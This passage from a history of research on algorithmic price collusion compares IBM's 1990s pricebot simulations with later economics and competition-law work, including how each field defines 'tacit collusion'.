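Calvano and colleagues ended their 2020 article by calling for experiments in which the competing algorithms differ. Kephart and colleagues had already tested six mixtures of pricing rules in 2000. Harrington suggested in 2018 that researchers might one day study markets with software agents on both sides. Chavez and Maes had built such a market in 1996, and a slide by Greenwald and Kephart from August 1999 listed studying adaptive buyers and sellers together as future work.

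Carissimo and colleagues treated the design of pricing software as a game. Each of two designers chooses one of 1,000 combinations of settings for a Q-learning agent, and the agents then compete for 40,000 rounds. They simulated all one million pairs of choices 40 times each and found a single equilibrium, in which prices were only slightly above the competitive level. They believed this kind of analysis was new in economics. IBM researchers had compared sellers' choice between three pricing rules to a prisoner's dilemma 25 years earlier, but they did not work out the full game.

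IBM's results would also have complicated Calvano and colleagues' argument, in the 2019 survey, that programs which follow rules without actively experimenting cannot collude unless their programmers design them to. They cite a 1990 theorem by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, which implies that in typical pricing games, sellers that keep choosing the best response to past prices end up charging no more than the Nash equilibrium price. Myoptimal sellers follow such a rule, yet in IBM's shopbot market they earned twice the equilibrium profit. The theorem does not cover that market because it requires that a seller never respond to a lower price by raising its own, and myoptimal sellers do so at the end of every price war.

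Harrington recalls that people in the 1990s expected easy search and cheap entry to make online competition intense, and he uses their mistake as a reason not to dismiss algorithmic collusion. He does not mention IBM's simulations, in which pricebots kept prices high despite shopbots, though they would have supported the same argument.

These repetitions suggest that the later researchers were not continuing IBM's programme. They do not prove that nobody had read the earlier papers, since anyone who simulates two identical programs will soon wonder what happens when the programs differ.

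### What each group meant by tacit collusion

The groups published in different places and wanted different things from their results.

| | IBM's computer scientists | Economists | Competition lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main question | How will pricing agents interact, and how should people design them? | Is the high price an equilibrium, and what keeps it there? | Is anyone liable? |
| Typical venues | Artificial intelligence conferences and computing journals | Economics journals such as the *American Economic Review* | Law reviews and hearings held by competition authorities |
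| Measure of success | Profitable agents and stable prices | Evidence that undercutting does not pay | A rule that courts and agencies can apply |
| "Tacit collusion" | Prices near the monopoly level without communication | High prices that rewards and punishments sustain | Coordination without an agreement |

Waltman and Kaymak, whom Calvano and colleagues describe as computer scientists, published their 2008 study in an economics journal. This may be why economists found it more easily than they found IBM's papers.

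When Greenwald and Kephart called the derivative followers' prices tacit collusion in 1999, they cited a 1988 textbook by the economist Jean Tirole. In Tirole's theory, sellers keep prices high without communicating because they expect retaliation if they undercut each other. Greenwald and Kephart also used the term for high prices without communication, but they left out the expectation of retaliation.

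Economists later made retaliation essential to the definition of collusion again. Harrington writes that people often mistake high prices for collusion when they are only its result. He defines collusion as a firm causing its rivals to charge high prices. Calvano and colleagues adopt his definition. They argue that firms would soon abandon programs that were bad at maximising profit, so high prices caused by such failures would hardly concern antitrust authorities. By this standard, the derivative followers had not colluded, and economists could reasonably treat IBM's best-known example of tacit collusion as something else.

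Lawyers use the term "tacit collusion" mainly for conduct the law does not cover. Sethi describes it as companies coordinating prices "simply by watching and matching each other's behavior", without an express agreement. Derivative followers do not fit this description because they do not use rivals' prices. IBM's Q-learners did respond to each other's prices, so they would have been more relevant to a lawyer looking for what Sethi calls the "liability gap".

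Other definitions of collusion remain in use alongside the economists'. Lee accepts that punishing an undercut and then returning to the old price is the signature of tacit collusion, but measures collusion by profits. By that measure, Gemini sellers colluded even though they seldom reacted to being undercut. Greenwald and Kephart used the term "collusion" similarly in 1999.

Carissimo and colleagues go further and conclude that economists have mistaken explicit collusion for tacit collusion, because they found that agents reached very high prices only when their designers chose settings to raise joint profits. This conclusion seems too strong, because it assumes that designers who act independently will find the best response to each other's settings. A shop could choose profitable settings by chance and keep them because it never tested others, without any agreement with its rival.

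### How IBM's pricing work ended

IBM's main papers on pricebots appeared between 1998 and 2002. Amy Greenwald had moved to Brown University by 2000, when Jeffrey Kephart and colleagues published their survey. By 2003 Kephart was promoting autonomic computing, the idea that computer systems should manage themselves with little human help. Meanwhile, the dot-com boom had collapsed, and many of the online shops that might have bought pricebots had closed.

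The timing suggests that the collapse reduced IBM's interest in pricebots and that Kephart's new project drew people away from them, but neither IBM nor the researchers seem to have said publicly why the pricing work stopped. The difficulty of using Q-learning with three or more sellers is not a convincing reason, because the group was already testing ways around it.

The change of subject may also have been smaller than it looks. According to Greenwald and Kephart's slides, the Information Economies project aimed to predict how billions of software agents would interact and to use those insights to design "agent strategies, protocols, and infrastructures". Pricing was one application, and managing large computer systems could be another.

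More than ten years passed between Tesauro and Kephart's 2002 paper and Mehra's first draft on robo-sellers. By the time lawyers took up the subject, IBM no longer had an active pricebot group that might have pointed out its earlier results.

### What would settle the question

Citations are imperfect evidence, because authors can leave out work that influenced them and cite work that did not. Acknowledgments help a little. In their 2020 article, Calvano and colleagues thank Ezrachi, Harrington, Klein, Kühn and Tadelis, who all took part in the debate of the 2010s, but nobody from IBM's group.

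The best evidence that the later research grew out of the shopbot work would be references to IBM's pricebots in the papers that started the legal debate (Mehra's first draft and Ezrachi and Stucke's 2015 working paper). It would be equally strong evidence if Calvano and his co-authors said that IBM's work gave them the idea for their experiment. Early drafts of their article could also show whether they discussed the IBM papers and later cut that discussion.

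It is more plausible that IBM's work influenced the 2020 experiment indirectly, through Waltman and Kaymak, who may have got the idea of using Q-learning in a market from Tesauro and Kephart. But they did not need IBM's work for this, because Sandholm and Crites had applied Q-learning to the prisoner's dilemma by 1996, before IBM built its first pricebot. Even if IBM had never studied pricing, economists would still have had Q-learning and lawyers the poster case, so the later research would probably have begun at about the same time.
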